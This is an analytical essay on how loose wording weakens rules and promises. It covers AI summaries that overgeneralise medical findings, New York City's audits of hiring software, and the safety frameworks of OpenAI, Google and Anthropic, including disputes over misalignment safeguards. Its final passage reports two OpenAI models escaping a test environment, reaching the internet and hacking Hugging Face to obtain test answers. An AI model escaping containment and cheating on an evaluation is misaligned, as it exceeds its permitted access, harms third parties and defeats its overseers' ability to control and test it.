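Suppose a laboratory writes that "18 of the 20 novices we tested in March failed to complete the procedure with the model's help." A summary might shorten this to "novices cannot complete the procedure with the model's help." This is easier to understand, but it changes the tense and drops the numbers, so readers can't tell that two novices succeeded. If the summary then adds that the laboratory should release the model, it also turns a finding into advice.

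The table shows how many texts out of 100 had at least one such broad conclusion when the models summarised abstracts from medical journals. Twenty of the original abstracts already had one.

| Model | Simple request for a summary | Request that stressed accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 31 | 24 |
| DeepSeek | 46 | 87 |
| ChatGPT-4o | 65 | 80 |
| LLaMA 3.3 70B | 89 | 93 |

Asking for accuracy helped with Claude but made the other three models worse. For models that let users control the randomness of the output, the lowest setting reduced the problem considerably.

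Peters and Chin-Yee also compared AI-written summaries of full medical articles with summaries that experts had written for a medical journal's digest. The odds of a broad conclusion were nearly five times as high in the AI summaries as in the expert ones, which did not differ significantly from the articles. Human summarisers can therefore be brief and still keep the limits of a finding. Peters and Chin-Yee checked only whether the broader conclusions went beyond the source, not whether they were true. They tested models from early 2025 and before, so the rates may not apply to current ones.

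The review *Legal document summarization* notes that one sentence in a judgment may contain a general holding, an exception that limits it and a remedy. Software that selects or scores whole sentences may lose one of the three while keeping the text fluent. Plain drafting doesn't fully prevent this. Putting the exception in its own sentence makes it easier to read, but also makes it easier for a summariser to delete without disrupting the surrounding text.

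### One clause rewritten twice

Amazon's clause, under which "the development team will apply appropriate safeguards" once "evaluations demonstrate" that a frontier model has crossed a Critical Capability Threshold, is short enough to rewrite in full. A plainer version that keeps every part might read:

> If tests show that one of our frontier models has crossed a Critical Capability Threshold, the team developing it will add appropriate safeguards. These thresholds are levels of ability that we define elsewhere in this framework.

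The rewrite uses plainer verbs and includes a pointer to the definition. It has to keep "appropriate", since "strong" would raise the requirement and "some" would lower it. It also has to avoid "our tests", because the original doesn't specify who runs the evaluations.

A communications team might prefer something more memorable:

> We put safeguards on our most dangerous models.

On the defensible reading most favourable to Amazon, the company could now do several things that the original rules out:

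- It could release a model that had crossed a threshold without any safeguards, provided that it considered some of its other models more dangerous.
- It could leave a bad test result unanswered, because no result obliges it to act.
- It could add a token safeguard, such as a warning notice on a model that can help people make biological weapons. "Appropriate" is a weak word, but nobody could defend that notice as appropriate in good faith.
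- It could leave the development team out and make no one responsible for the work.

The short version is stricter in one respect. Amazon's clause takes effect only when evaluations demonstrate that a model has crossed a threshold, so poor testing can keep the duty from arising. The short version has no such condition, so it covers more cases, as the invented norm did without its trigger. For example, it covers a model whose danger became obvious through misuse after release.

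The careful rewrite keeps the original's gaps, but its plain wording makes them easier for an ordinary reader to notice. The reader can then ask who decides what is appropriate.

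## Leaving open who is covered and what counts as passing: New York's audits of hiring software

In New York City, employers largely decide for themselves whether a law on hiring software applies to them. Local Law 144, which the city began to enforce in July 2023, was the first law anywhere to require bias audits of commercial AI systems. Two research teams and a state auditor have since examined how companies and the city responded, and their work provides good evidence about the law's gaps.

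### What the law requires

The law concerns software that scores, ranks or selects job candidates. Employers may not use such a tool unless it has had a bias audit within the past year, and they must publish information about the audit and notify candidates (NYC Department of Consumer and Worker Protection, *Automated Employment Decision Tools (AEDT)*). The table lists the law's parts, drawing on *Null Compliance* (Wright, Muenster and colleagues, 2024) and *Critical audit of NYC’s AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers* (DLA Piper, 2026).

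| Part | Local Law 144 |
|---|---|
| Bound party | Employers and employment agencies, but not the companies that build the tools |
| Trigger | Using a tool to "substantially assist or replace" human discretion; each employer judges whether its own use qualifies |
| Required act | A yearly independent audit, a public summary and notices to candidates |
| Threshold | None for the audit's results |
| Test method | Exact formulas for comparing groups of candidates |
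| Evidence | A summary on the employer's own website, with no public register |
| Judge | A city department checks whether employers comply, but nobody has to judge the results |
| Consequence | $500 to $1,500 per violation per day, with no definition of a single violation |

The test method is the most detailed part. For a tool that selects candidates, the auditor calculates a selection rate for each sex and each racial or ethnic group, and for combinations of the two. This is the number of people selected divided by the number who applied. The auditor then divides each group's rate by the highest group's rate to get its impact ratio. Gerchick, Encarnación and colleagues (2025), in *Auditing the Audits*, give an example in which 100 men and 100 women apply, and the tool selects 50 of the men and 40 of the women:

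- Selection rate for men: 50 / 100 = 0.5
- Selection rate for women: 40 / 100 = 0.4
- Impact ratio for women: 0.4 / 0.5 = 0.8

The result is exactly at the threshold of the four-fifths rule, a rule of thumb in American discrimination law. Under federal guidelines from 1978, agencies generally regard a ratio below 0.8 as evidence that a hiring method harms a group, although it doesn't prove illegal discrimination. If the tool had selected 39 women, the ratio would have been 0.78. Federal support for this approach is now less certain. *AI Hiring Lawsuits Shaping Employment Law* (Mills, 2026) describes a June 2026 federal memo arguing that enforcement based on unequal outcomes contradicts the main federal law against employment discrimination.

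Local Law 144 requires employers to publish the ratio but does not mention the four-fifths rule or any other pass mark. The city's FAQ, which Wright and colleagues quote, states that "the law does not require any specific actions based on the results". An employer could publish a ratio of 0.3 and keep using the tool without breaking this law, though it might break others.

Exact formulas also don't guarantee a useful measurement. For tools that give scores, the auditor compares the share of each group that scored above the sample median. If 50 of 100 men and 50 of 100 women score above it, the impact ratio is 1. But if the employer interviews only the top 20 candidates, and 15 of them are men, it selects 5% of the women and 15% of the men, a ratio of about 0.33. Gerchick and colleagues call the median unrealistic because employers set their own cut-offs.

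The law is also permissive about the data used in the formulas. Auditors can pool data from several employers that use the same tool, so an employer may post an audit that contains little or none of its own data. If there is too little real data, auditors can use test data. Gerchick and colleagues found audits based on randomly generated scores, and others in which the test data produced identical selection rates for every group. Such an audit applies the required formulas but reveals almost nothing about the tool. The same risk applies to audits of frontier AI developers.

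Auditors even calculated the impact ratio differently. In 54 percent of the audits, at least one impact ratio was above 1, which is impossible if the auditor divides by the highest group's rate. Most of these audits came from a single firm, which used a different comparison group.

### Who decides whether the law applies

The city's rules define "substantially assist or replace" by how much influence the software has. An employer's use of a tool is in scope if the employer does any of the following:

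- relies only on the tool's output
- gives the output more weight than any other criterion
- uses the output to overrule other conclusions, including human ones

Suppose two employers lease the same scoring software. The first gives the score 60 percent of the weight and an interview 40 percent, so it needs an audit. The second gives each 50 percent and never lets the score overrule anything else, so it needs no audit, although the software and any bias in it are the same. A candidate can't see these weights, and Wright and colleagues note that the law has no formal procedure for challenging an employer's decision that the law doesn't apply to it.

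The city narrowed the definition while writing the rules, as Crowell & Moring's *Artificial Intelligence in Employment* (2023) recorded at the time. Gerchick and colleagues cite an analysis of the public comments that found industry lobbying had shaped the definition.

Wright and colleagues tested the law from a job seeker's point of view in October and November 2023. They trained 155 Cornell University students to search for audit reports and notices from 391 employers, most of which had hired Cornell graduates. The students spent up to 30 minutes on each employer and did not submit applications, so they could not see notices that employers send only to applicants. Students often found nothing after clicking through an average of 17 pages for a notice and 19 for an audit report.

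After checking the students' findings and emailing the employers, the researchers had 18 audit reports and 13 notices. Of the 267 employers advertising jobs in New York, 14 had published a report and 12 a notice. Only 11 employers in the whole sample had published both.

Outsiders who find no document cannot tell whether the employer has broken the law or is outside its scope, a situation the researchers call null compliance. They list seven possible explanations for a missing document, with different legal consequences. The evidence therefore doesn't show that about 95 percent of the employers were breaking the law.

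| Why an outsider may find nothing | Is it a breach? |
|---|---|
| The employer uses no such tool | No |
| It uses a tool but does not know about the law | Yes, if the use is in scope |
| It uses a tool but has decided that the law does not apply | Only if the decision is wrong |
| It is still looking for an auditor | Yes, if it is already using the tool |
| It had an audit and chose not to publish it | Yes, if the use is in scope |
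| It sends its notices by email or post | No |
| It published the documents somewhere hard to find | Possibly, because the summary must be clear and conspicuous |

Null compliance describes what the public knows, and each employer still either complies or doesn't. Because the public can't tell which employers used tools in scope, it can't calculate a compliance rate. The 18 reports would be an excellent result if only 20 of the 391 employers used such tools, but a dismal one if 300 did. Some employers may also publish audits without having to, which would inflate the count. One posted an audit with a long disclaimer arguing that its tool was not in scope.

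Of the 26 employers that completed a survey, 23 answered that the law did not apply to them, which suggests that scope matters a great deal. Some of them may have been right, and employers that replied may differ from those that did not, but an outsider cannot check either point.

### What the published ratios leave out

Only nine of the 386 impact ratios that Wright and colleagues collected from employers' published reports were below 0.8. Yet auditors interviewed for a companion study, Groves, Metcalf and colleagues' *Auditing Work*, said that many, if not most, of the tools on the market violate the four-fifths rule. Several of the auditors also had clients who had paid for an audit and then declined to publish it.

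Although New York City set no pass mark of its own, employers have a reason to withhold results that fall below the federal one, because withholding them can be cheaper than publishing. A published ratio of 0.6 gives federal regulators and private lawyers evidence for a discrimination case, and no federal rule protects an employer that publishes voluntarily or under a local law. Wright and colleagues put the maximum fine under Local Law 144 at $547,500 a year, assuming one violation every day, and point out that a federal case can cost much more.

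Gerchick and colleagues, two of whom work for the American Civil Liberties Union (ACLU), later searched for more than a year and gathered a larger collection of 44 reports, covering 116 audits published between July 2023 and early November 2024. These included audits for about 2 percent of the Fortune 500, the largest American companies by revenue. An industry report found that more than 98 percent of those companies use software to track applicants, although the law does not cover all such software.

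In this collection, 53 percent of the audits had at least one impact ratio below 0.8. That is compatible with nine low ratios out of 386, because each audit contains many ratios and a single low one is enough to count. Some companies therefore publish unfavourable results rather than withholding them. The low ratios all came from comparisons by race or ethnicity, or by race and sex combined, and none came from comparisons by sex alone.

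Many applicants do not state their race or sex, and auditors leave them out of the ratios. This was the case for at least some applicants in 83 percent of the audits, and in several audits the people left out far outnumbered those included. To find out how much this could matter, Gerchick and colleagues assumed that all the missing applicants belonged to one group. If x applicants are missing, the group's selection rate must then lie between these limits:

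- Lowest rate: selected / (applied + x)
- Highest rate: (selected + x) / (applied + x)

They divided both limits by the rate of the most selected group, which they left unchanged, and repeated the calculation for each group.

In a hypothetical case, a tool selects 50 of 100 men and 45 of 100 women, and another 20 applicants don't state their sex. The audit reports that women were selected at 0.90 times the rate of men, a comfortable ratio, but it could change if the sex of the other 20 were known.

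| Assumption about the 20 missing applicants | Selection rate for women | Impact ratio |
|---|---|---|
| Left out, as in the audit | 45 / 100 = 0.450 | 0.90 |
| All are women, and the tool rejected them all | 45 / 120 = 0.375 | 0.75 |
| All are women, and the tool selected them all | 65 / 120 = 0.542 | 1.08 |
| Ten are women, and the tool rejected those ten | 45 / 110 = 0.409 | 0.82 |

The apparent pass becomes a failure in the second row. When the researchers applied this method to the real audits that disclosed how many applicants were missing, 70 percent of the impact ratios could have been below 0.8. They acknowledge that the missing applicants are unlikely to come from a single group. The share falls to 28 percent if the missing applicants have the same mix of groups as the others, as in the last row. This second figure is more plausible, but it is still a worst case. Both figures are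 shares of ratios that could be below 0.8, so neither is an estimate of how many tools actually fail.

The rules allow auditors to omit from the results any group that makes up less than 2 percent of the data. Wright and colleagues found that 20 percent of impact ratios were missing for this reason, mostly those of Indigenous groups.

### How the city checked

In December 2025, the New York State Comptroller, whose office audits public agencies, published a review of how the city enforced the law between July 2023 and June 2025. According to the law firm DLA Piper, the review called the enforcement system "ineffective". A second account, Timko and Schmidt's *NY State Audits Local Law 144 Enforcement, NYC Promises Improvements*, comes from DCI Consulting, which conducts many of these bias audits.

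The city's Department of Consumer and Worker Protection reviewed the published audits of 32 companies and found one problem. The Comptroller's staff reviewed the same companies and found at least 17 potential violations, involving the quality of the audits, the independence of the auditors, the data and methods, and publication. The department had not used its own enforcement workbook or consulted the city's technology office.

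Timko and Schmidt add that the 32 companies came from lists compiled by researchers at Cornell and the ACLU. Those lists included only companies that had published an audit, so even a perfect review could not have caught an employer that had wrongly decided the law did not apply to it.

The department relied mostly on complaints to catch such employers. The Comptroller's staff tested this by calling 311, the city's general information line, with complaints about hiring tools. Three quarters of the calls never reached the department, and one caller was told to complain to the employer. Better call handling would have helped only somewhat, because a candidate who gets no notice has little reason to suspect that software was involved.

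Wright and colleagues wrote that the law gave the department no power to investigate proactively, whereas the Comptroller concluded that the department could act without a complaint but rarely did.

The department replied that it saw no evidence of widespread non-compliance and that it relied on complaints because its resources were limited. Under null compliance, however, one would expect such evidence to be lacking whether or not employers were complying. The department fully accepted 10 of the 13 recommendations and part of another. It promised to route complaints properly, monitor yearly audits and consult technical experts, but declined to set up a process for finding violations without complaints or to fully investigate the potential violations the Comptroller had found.

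The department's approach has changed since then. Sam Levine, who previously led consumer protection at the Federal Trade Commission, became commissioner in early 2026. WilmerHale's *Don’t Try This in New York City* (2026) reports that the department now has a larger budget, more staff and a new research and analytics division, and that algorithmic decision-making is one of its priorities. The law firm advises companies to inventory their automated hiring tools. In October 2026, The Chief's *As AI threatens workers, NYC moves towards regulation and protections* described a city strategy that emphasises enforcing existing laws. More staff and expertise should help the department find faulty audits and missing notices, but the law still sets no pass mark for the audits.

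### What the law achieved

The law created a market for audits. Gerchick and colleagues counted 11 auditing firms, and Galdon Clavell and González Sendino (2025), in *What we learned while automating bias detection in AI hiring systems*, describe software that their auditing company built to help employers comply. But after interviewing 16 experts and practitioners, Groves and colleagues concluded that the law had not effectively established an auditing regime, partly because it left key terms unclear. Demand for repeat audits also looks uneven, since Gerchick and colleagues could find a 2024 follow-up for only 13 of the 25 reports from 2023.

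It also made some data public. Without the published audits, nobody outside the companies could have discovered the random test scores or calculated the effect of missing applicants. The researchers combined the results into an open dataset that others can use to check future audits.

Wright and colleagues think the law's main benefit is that it makes employers stop to measure their tools and discuss whether they need them. One employer told them it had chosen to comply by not using its automated tools for jobs in New York. For this employer, the law was not trivially satisfied, because it changed what the company did. It is harder to know whether candidates benefited, since employers don't have to publish comparable figures about human recruiters.

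### Separating the three gaps

Nobody knows how many employers use hiring tools that the law covers, so no study can determine how much of the shortage of audit reports comes from the law leaving open who is covered and how much from weak enforcement.

Suppose 100 employers use scoring software, and 30 of them have tools with an impact ratio below 0.8. The open definition lets 80 employers, including 24 with low ratios, argue that they are out of scope. Six of the remaining 20 have low ratios. Because enforcement is weak, these six keep their results secret and continue to use their tools, while the other 14 publish theirs.

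| Change to the law or its enforcement | Employers that publish an audit | Low-ratio tools withdrawn |
|---|---|---|
| None | 14 | 0 |
| Strict enforcement | 20 | 0 |
| A definition that covers all 100 | 70 | 0 |
| A pass mark of 0.8 | 14 | 0 |
| Strict enforcement and the wider definition | 100 | 0 |
| Strict enforcement and the pass mark | 14 | 6 |
| All three | 70 | 30 |

Widening the definition increases publication the most. But employers withdraw low-ratio tools only when the law has both a pass mark and strict enforcement, and even then the open scope limits the effect to six of the 30 tools. The example leaves out publicity and the fear of lawsuits, which might lead some employers to drop a tool before they had to publish a bad result. The law's designers were counting on that pressure, which also depends on employers having to publish.

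The proposed repairs need little text. Wright and colleagues suggest covering any system that turns job seekers' data into a simplified score or ranking, however the employer claims to use it. This definition would be shorter than the current one and leave employers much less to interpret. They also suggest a minimum impact ratio, even if it is arbitrary and blunt, and a common repository for audit reports. Gerchick and colleagues would require employers to register an audit with the city before using a tool. If the law's scope were also clear, anyone could identify a breach when a tool known to be in use had no entry.

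The repairs have drawbacks. A wider definition would make some employers pay to audit tools that barely affect their decisions. A pass mark would also give employers more reason to exploit the parts of the law that are still loose. An employer with a ratio of 0.78 might look for a pool of data that produced 0.81, and the current rules on pooling might well let it use one.

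## Optional verbs, exceptions and overrides in AI companies' promises

New York City wrote its law on hiring software and can fine employers who break it. AI companies have much more control over their voluntary promises, because they write or negotiate the wording and usually decide for themselves whether they have kept them. How much a promise rules out can therefore depend on wording like "may", "where appropriate" and "if we deem".

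### Promises to the White House and at Seoul

In July 2023, seven AI companies, including OpenAI, Google and Anthropic, made eight voluntary commitments to the White House. Eight more companies signed in September, and Apple followed a year later. The companies promised to do the following until regulation covered the same issues:

- attack their own models to find dangerous behaviour (red-teaming)
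- share information about risks
- protect model weights, the learned numbers that a thief could use to run a copy of the model
- reward outsiders who report flaws
- help people recognise AI-generated content
- report publicly on their models
- study risks to society
- support work on problems such as climate change

At first, the commitments applied only to models "overall more powerful than the current industry frontier", which included GPT-4, so a company that stayed slightly behind its competitors could have signed without any of its models ever being covered. In September the White House changed the comparison to the signing company's own best model, which brought in smaller companies' new flagship models.

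Wang, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?*, scored all 16 companies on what they had published by the end of 2024. The average score was 53 percent, with Apple lowest at 13 percent and OpenAI highest at 83 percent. The text of the eight commitments gave no criteria for what counted as keeping them, so the researchers divided them into 30 yes-or-no indicators. A company scored 1 on an indicator if its own documents showed that it had done what the indicator described, and 0 if the researchers did not find enough evidence.

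The seventh commitment shows how much they had to add. In it, companies "commit generally to empowering trust and safety teams", to advancing safety research and privacy, and to protecting children. The researchers turned this into four questions:

- Does the company empower its trust and safety teams?
- Does it advance AI safety research?
- Does it take steps to advance privacy?
- Does it take steps to protect children?

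These four questions are easier to answer than the original, but they still don't settle what "empower" means. A team might count as empowered if it has a budget, or only if it can stop a release. When scorers disagreed about an indicator, the researchers wrote more specific criteria for it. The questions also omit the commitment's final promise, to "proactively manage the risks of AI". A company with a low score could therefore fairly object that it never agreed to this test.

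Companies scored lowest on protecting model weights, averaging 17 percent, with 11 of the 16 scoring zero. These scores don't show that their security was poor, because only the commitment on public reporting obliged companies to publish anything, and a company with excellent security has good reason not to describe it to potential thieves. Some signatories also develop few models of their own, so they may have had little to protect. As with New York's missing audit reports, outsiders can't tell whether a low score reflects poor security, secrecy or having little to protect.

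High scores are also uncertain, because a company may have satisfied a commitment trivially, by publishing evidence of work it would have done anyway. Wang and colleagues recommend that future commitments specify what evidence is enough to show completion. They also suggest that companies report after six months on what they did, partly to clarify whether the commitments changed anything.

The Frontier AI Safety Commitments, which companies began signing at the Seoul summit in May 2024, added a promise that is easier to check. Signatories agreed to publish a safety framework with risk thresholds and the precautions they would take when a model reached them. Stelling, Murray and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks*, counted twelve companies that had done so and six signatories that had not, including Mistral AI and Zhipu AI. Unlike a missing audit in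 New York, a missing framework is clearly a broken promise, because the list of signatories is public. But each company chooses its own thresholds and precautions, so it could keep the promise by publishing a framework that didn't change what it does.

### Whether OpenAI's framework demands anything

*The 2025 OpenAI Preparedness Framework does not guarantee any AI risk mitigation* (Coggins, Saeri and colleagues, 2025) examines how strongly the framework pushes the people who apply it. Its categories come from a theory of how objects make actions easier or harder. For example, a locked door refuses entry, while a sign asking visitors to knock only makes a request. People can ignore a request or an encouragement, but they cannot work around a demand or a refusal. Allowing an action is neutral.

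The researchers applied these categories to OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025), which covers biological and chemical weapons, cybersecurity, and AI that speeds up AI research. Under the framework, a Safety Advisory Group of OpenAI leaders recommends safeguards, the chief executive or a delegate makes the final decision, and a committee of the board oversees it. The table shows three of the clauses the researchers classified.

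| Clause in OpenAI's framework | Classification by Coggins and colleagues |
|---|---|
| OpenAI's leadership "can approve or reject" the advisory group's recommendations | Allows the chief executive to reject safety advice |
| The board "may reverse a decision" or order a different one if needed | Requests that the board step in |
| OpenAI removes the risk levels "low" and "medium" because it had not used them in practice | Encourages the release of models with medium capabilities |

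The first classification is convincing, because "can" covers both approval and rejection. The other two are more doubtful. The board "may" use its power but is not asked to, so "allows" seems more accurate than "requests". Dropping the label "medium" also leaves OpenAI free to release such models, which is weaker than encouraging it to. However, the researchers point out that OpenAI had already released its o1 model after rating it medium for two kinds of risk.

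The paper's main conclusion is that the framework demands nothing, partly because it is "materially nothing more than a PDF file". That reason confuses what a norm excludes with whether anybody enforces it. By the same reasoning, a criminal code would demand nothing, since it is also only a document.

The framework also contains stronger clauses, worded as demands, that they did not classify. Models that reach the High capability level "must have safeguards that sufficiently minimize the associated risk of severe harm" before release. If a model reaches the higher Critical level, OpenAI has to "halt further development" until it has specified suitable safeguards.

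### What an executive override removes

The chief executive's power to overrule the advisory group could still make these demands ineffective. The framework gives the chief executive "all final decisions, including accepting any residual risks", and allows decisions without the group's participation. But someone has to make the final decision, and giving the advisory group a veto would only move that decision to the group.

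Whether the override matters depends on how specific the rest of the clause is. Suppose a framework prohibits the release of any model that scores above 20 on a named test, and the chief executive releases one that scored 45. The override only gives the chief executive the authority to decide, so the company has still broken its promise, and any employee who knows the score can point this out.

Now suppose the framework requires safeguards that "sufficiently minimize" the risk. The advisory group finds the safeguards insufficient, and the chief executive disagrees. The chief executive then decides what "sufficiently" means, unless the safeguards are so poor that nobody could defend them in good faith. With this override, the clause no longer rules out most of what it would otherwise have ruled out.

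Much of OpenAI's framework resembles the second case. For instance, a model reaches the High threshold for cybersecurity if it "removes existing bottlenecks to scaling cyber operations", and OpenAI decides whether it does using "holistic judgment" as well as test results. Coggins and colleagues therefore go too far when they conclude that the framework guarantees nothing, but they are right that it relies heavily on one person.

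The board's committee is the main check on the chief executive. Coggins and colleagues object that the chief executive co-leads it, but their evidence is OpenAI's 2024 announcement of the committee's founding, which doesn't show who led it a year later. An easier check would be for OpenAI to publish every decision that goes against the advisory group's advice. OpenAI promises to publish its reasoning for major releases, but it does not explicitly promise to disclose when the chief executive has overruled the group.

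### How firm the twelve frameworks are

Stelling and colleagues scored the twelve published frameworks on 65 weighted criteria based on risk management in industries such as aviation and nuclear power. Anthropic scored highest at 34 percent, followed by OpenAI at 33. The median was 18 percent, and Cohere scored lowest at 8. OpenAI's 33 percent is compatible with its 83 percent on the White House commitments, because the earlier score measured evidence that the company had done what it promised, while this one compares its written policy with a demanding ideal.

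A company that adopted the best existing provision on every criterion would score 54 percent, three times the median. Suppose one company scores 75 and 10 on two equally weighted criteria, and another scores 10 and 75. Each averages 42.5, but a company that combined their best provisions would score 75. In the actual scores, the gap was largest for governance, which covers who makes decisions and who checks them. The median there was 20 percent, and a company with the best provisions combined would score 75 percent.

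This makes it harder for a company to argue that a firmer promise is impossible when a competitor has already made it. It doesn't show that one company could keep all the best promises at once, or that the companies that made these promises are keeping them. The researchers scored only what the frameworks contain, and they note that xAI released Grok 4 without a model card after committing to share test results. They also disclose that their organisation, SaferAI, helped write the framework of G42, an AI company that came third.

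Anthropic's first place is out of date because the researchers scored its May 2025 policy, which the company replaced in February 2026. Gallagher writes in *AI companies are testing the limits of their own safety commitments* that the new version dropped the central commitment to pause development if the company could not meet its safety thresholds. The article presents findings of the Midas Project, a watchdog group that tracks such changes.

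The researchers gave lower scores to optional wording, which most of the companies use for major steps such as pausing development. The invented promises below show how much a few words can change a promise.

| Promise about a model that fails a safety test | What would break it |
|---|---|
| "We will pause training." | Continuing to train |
| "We will pause training where appropriate." | Continuing when nobody could defend that in good faith |
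| "We will consider pausing training." | Not discussing a pause |
| "We may pause training." | Nothing |

A firm verb doesn't make a promise binding if the conditions around it are loose. OpenAI promises that it "will work with third-parties to independently evaluate models", but only if it deems that a release warrants deeper testing, and only "when available and feasible". The company could keep this promise without arranging any outside testing if it never deemed such testing warranted.

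Besides the need to adapt to new technology, a serious argument for flexible promises is that a firm one can distort the judgement that triggers it. Gallagher quotes Holden Karnofsky, who helped design Anthropic's original policy, as saying it created "an enormous amount of pressure to declare our systems lack relevant capabilities." Karnofsky did not think Anthropic had made unreasonable decisions as a result. But a company that runs its own tests and has to pause whenever it finds a dangerous capability has a strong reason not to find one. Replacing "will pause" with "may pause" relieves this pressure by removing the constraint, but using an outside tester would relieve it and keep the constraint.

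### Clauses that depend on competitors

Some frameworks also allow a company to lower its safeguards because of what another company has done. Under OpenAI's framework, the case arises when another developer releases a model with High or Critical capability without comparable safeguards. OpenAI may then reduce its own safeguards in that area if it meets these conditions:

- It has rigorously confirmed that the other release happened.
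- It judges that the change does not "meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm".
- It acknowledges the change publicly.
- It keeps its safeguards more protective than the other developer's and shares information to support this claim.

The reasoning is that safeguards achieve less once people can get the same help elsewhere. If a terrorist can already use a competitor's unprotected model, blocking the same request in OpenAI's model may prevent little harm while inconveniencing legitimate users.

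Suppose five companies have similar models, and each blocks 95 of every 100 dangerous requests. A sixth company then releases a comparable model that blocks only 40. If the other five have a clause like OpenAI's, each could reduce its safeguards until it blocks 41, provided it judges the added risk to be small, and the least careful company would then have set the level for everyone. The clause prevents an endless decline, because the five must stay above the sixth. But they might lower their safeguards again if a seventh company blocked only 10, and no condition explicitly requires them to restore their safeguards if the careless companies improve.

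Each company's judgement could also be correct while the combined result is bad. If every reduction adds a small risk that no one would call meaningful, five reductions may together add a substantial risk. Stelling and colleagues similarly warn that measuring risk against competitors could lead companies to collectively weaken their safeguards.

The public acknowledgement is probably the most useful of OpenAI's conditions, because it would at least tell outsiders that the company had relaxed its safeguards. But a second passage in the framework also concerns competitors. When the advisory group assesses whether safeguards are sufficient, it also considers "the baseline risk from other deployments", and this passage includes no separate duty to announce anything. On the reading most favourable to OpenAI, a competitor's careless release could make weaker safeguards "sufficient" without the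 company invoking the clause. A critic could reply that the more specific clause should take priority, but the framework doesn't explain how the two passages fit together.

### Google's Deep Think and "meaningful new capabilities"

On 12 February 2026, Google released an update to Deep Think, a reasoning mode for its Gemini 3 model. Gallagher reports that the updated mode scored 84.6 percent on ARC-AGI-2, a test of symbolic reasoning, compared with 31.1 percent for Gemini 3 Pro. Google's Frontier Safety Framework commits the company to re-evaluating a model when an update brings "meaningful new capabilities or a material increase in performance".

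The Midas Project asked Google whether it had published new risk evaluations. A spokesperson replied that Deep Think ran on the older Gemini 3 Pro, so the existing evaluations applied. After a further question, the spokesperson added that Google had run extra safety evaluations, which confirmed that the model "was safe to launch." Google released Gemini 3.1 Pro a week later, with a separate model card. Gallagher infers that the updated Deep Think had been running on this newer model. If so, the public had used the newer model for seven days while Google cited evaluations of its predecessor. The timing makes the inference plausible but doesn't prove it.

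The first reply, that a new mode on an old model doesn't count as an update, would mean that no improvement in the mode could require a new evaluation. That reading is hard to defend, because the framework's wording concerns what a system can do, which is also the source of the added danger. Google would have a better argument about the size of the improvement. A higher score on abstract puzzles need not mean greater skill at building weapons, and it would be fairer to compare the update with the previous Deep Think than with the ordinary model. Even so, a jump from 31 to 85 percent is a strong reason to check.

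The second reply makes the argument about the trigger less important, because Google may have done what the clause requires anyway. As Gallagher quotes it, the clause requires evaluations but does not mention publishing them, so Google kept this promise if it ran suitable tests, even without releasing the results. It may have broken the promise if the additional tests were superficial, but nobody outside the company can tell which happened.

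Google could make the clause much clearer by adding one sentence. For example, it could commit to publishing a dated evaluation whenever a new model or mode improves on the last evaluated one by a fixed amount on any of several named tests. The company could still try to influence the scores, but it could no longer argue about whether a large improvement was "meaningful".

### GPT-5.3-Codex and the wording OpenAI called ambiguous

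Also in February 2026, OpenAI released GPT-5.3-Codex, a model for writing software and the first that the company treated as High in cybersecurity. A table in OpenAI's Preparedness Framework lists the safeguards required for models at this level. For large-scale use inside the company, they include "safeguards meeting High standard against misalignment", which are precautions against a model that deceives its developers or works against their intentions.

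OpenAI's *GPT-5.3-Codex System Card* (2026) acknowledges that the company's monitoring of internal use would have been inadequate for a formal report on such safeguards, because it did not check the model's actions as they happened. OpenAI argued that the framework did not require the safeguards in this case. According to the card, the company had "recently realized" that the framework's wording was ambiguous. It had meant to require the safeguards only when High cyber capability occurs "in conjunction with" long-range autonomy, the ability to carry out a long series of actions without human direction. OpenAI did not believe the model had this ability.

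The Midas Project accused OpenAI of breaking its own framework. This could have legal consequences, because California's Senate Bill 53 had required large developers to follow their published frameworks since January. OpenAI replied that it had completed its full testing process and was "confident in our compliance" (Nolan 2026, *OpenAI disputes watchdog’s claim it violated California’s new AI safety law*). Nathan Calvin, general counsel of the advocacy group Encode, had read the documents and did not find them ambiguous. The state attorney general's office declined to say whether it was investigating.

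The framework gives OpenAI's reading some support. The phrase "in conjunction with" appears in the table's second column, which lists risks, and introduces the risk that a model with long-range autonomy could get past OpenAI's technical controls. If each safeguard in the third column responds to a risk in the second, the misalignment safeguards might apply only when this risk is present.

The critics have the better argument, though. The column on safeguards contains no condition about autonomy. Another table in the framework already calls for a misalignment report when a model combines long-range autonomy with High capability in any area OpenAI tracks. If the cybersecurity requirement applied only to autonomous models, it would add little to this general rule. *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework*, a reader's commentary on the new framework, had described cybersecurity as the only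 category that triggers these safeguards. This suggests the critics did not invent their reading after the release, although the remark was made in passing and doesn't show how its author would have treated a model without autonomy.

An appendix to the framework narrows the dispute by allowing OpenAI to meet the misalignment requirement if it establishes that a model can't carry out tasks autonomously. If OpenAI could have proved this, it could have complied on either reading, so the readings differ only when the tests are inconclusive.

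| What tests show about long-range autonomy | Critics' reading | OpenAI's reading |
|---|---|---|
| The model has it | OpenAI must add safeguards | OpenAI must add safeguards |
| The model lacks it | The proof itself meets the requirement | No requirement |
| The tests cannot settle it | OpenAI must add safeguards | No requirement |

OpenAI's situation was close to the one in the table's last row. In the system card, OpenAI acknowledged that it did "not currently have robust evaluations" for long-range autonomy and relied on substitute tests. A spokesperson told Nolan that these tests, together with internal experts' judgement, had not shown that the model had this ability. The Midas Project replied that an earlier, weaker OpenAI model had already led public rankings for completing tasks autonomously.

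OpenAI had no definitive evidence that GPT-5.3-Codex had reached the High level for hacking ability, but it applied the cybersecurity safeguards because it could not rule this out. That was the cautious choice, and the dispute would not have arisen without it. For autonomy, however, the company treated the lack of evidence as a reason not to act.

Under the constraint test, the clause did not rule out OpenAI's release, because the company's reading is weak but probably defensible. A neutral judge might well have chosen the critics' reading, but none ruled before the release. Adding either "if the model also has long-range autonomy" (OpenAI's reading) or "whether or not the model has long-range autonomy" (the critics' reading) would have made the meaning clear. OpenAI explained its reading in the document that accompanied the model, so outsiders could not object before the company had acted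 on it.

### The same framework at the Critical level

In July 2026, two OpenAI models broke out of a closed test environment, reached the internet and hacked Hugging Face, another AI company, to find the answers to a cybersecurity test. One was the newly released GPT-5.6 Sol, and the other was a more capable, unreleased model. They reportedly worked without human direction for days (Nolan, 2026, *AI safety experts say OpenAI’s rogue models may mean the company has*). The Midas Project's founder, Tyler Johnston, argued that OpenAI could no longer cite its models' lack of autonomy as a reason to omit misalignment safeguards. This is fair for the models involved, but it doesn't show that OpenAI had misjudged GPT-5.3-Codex five months earlier.

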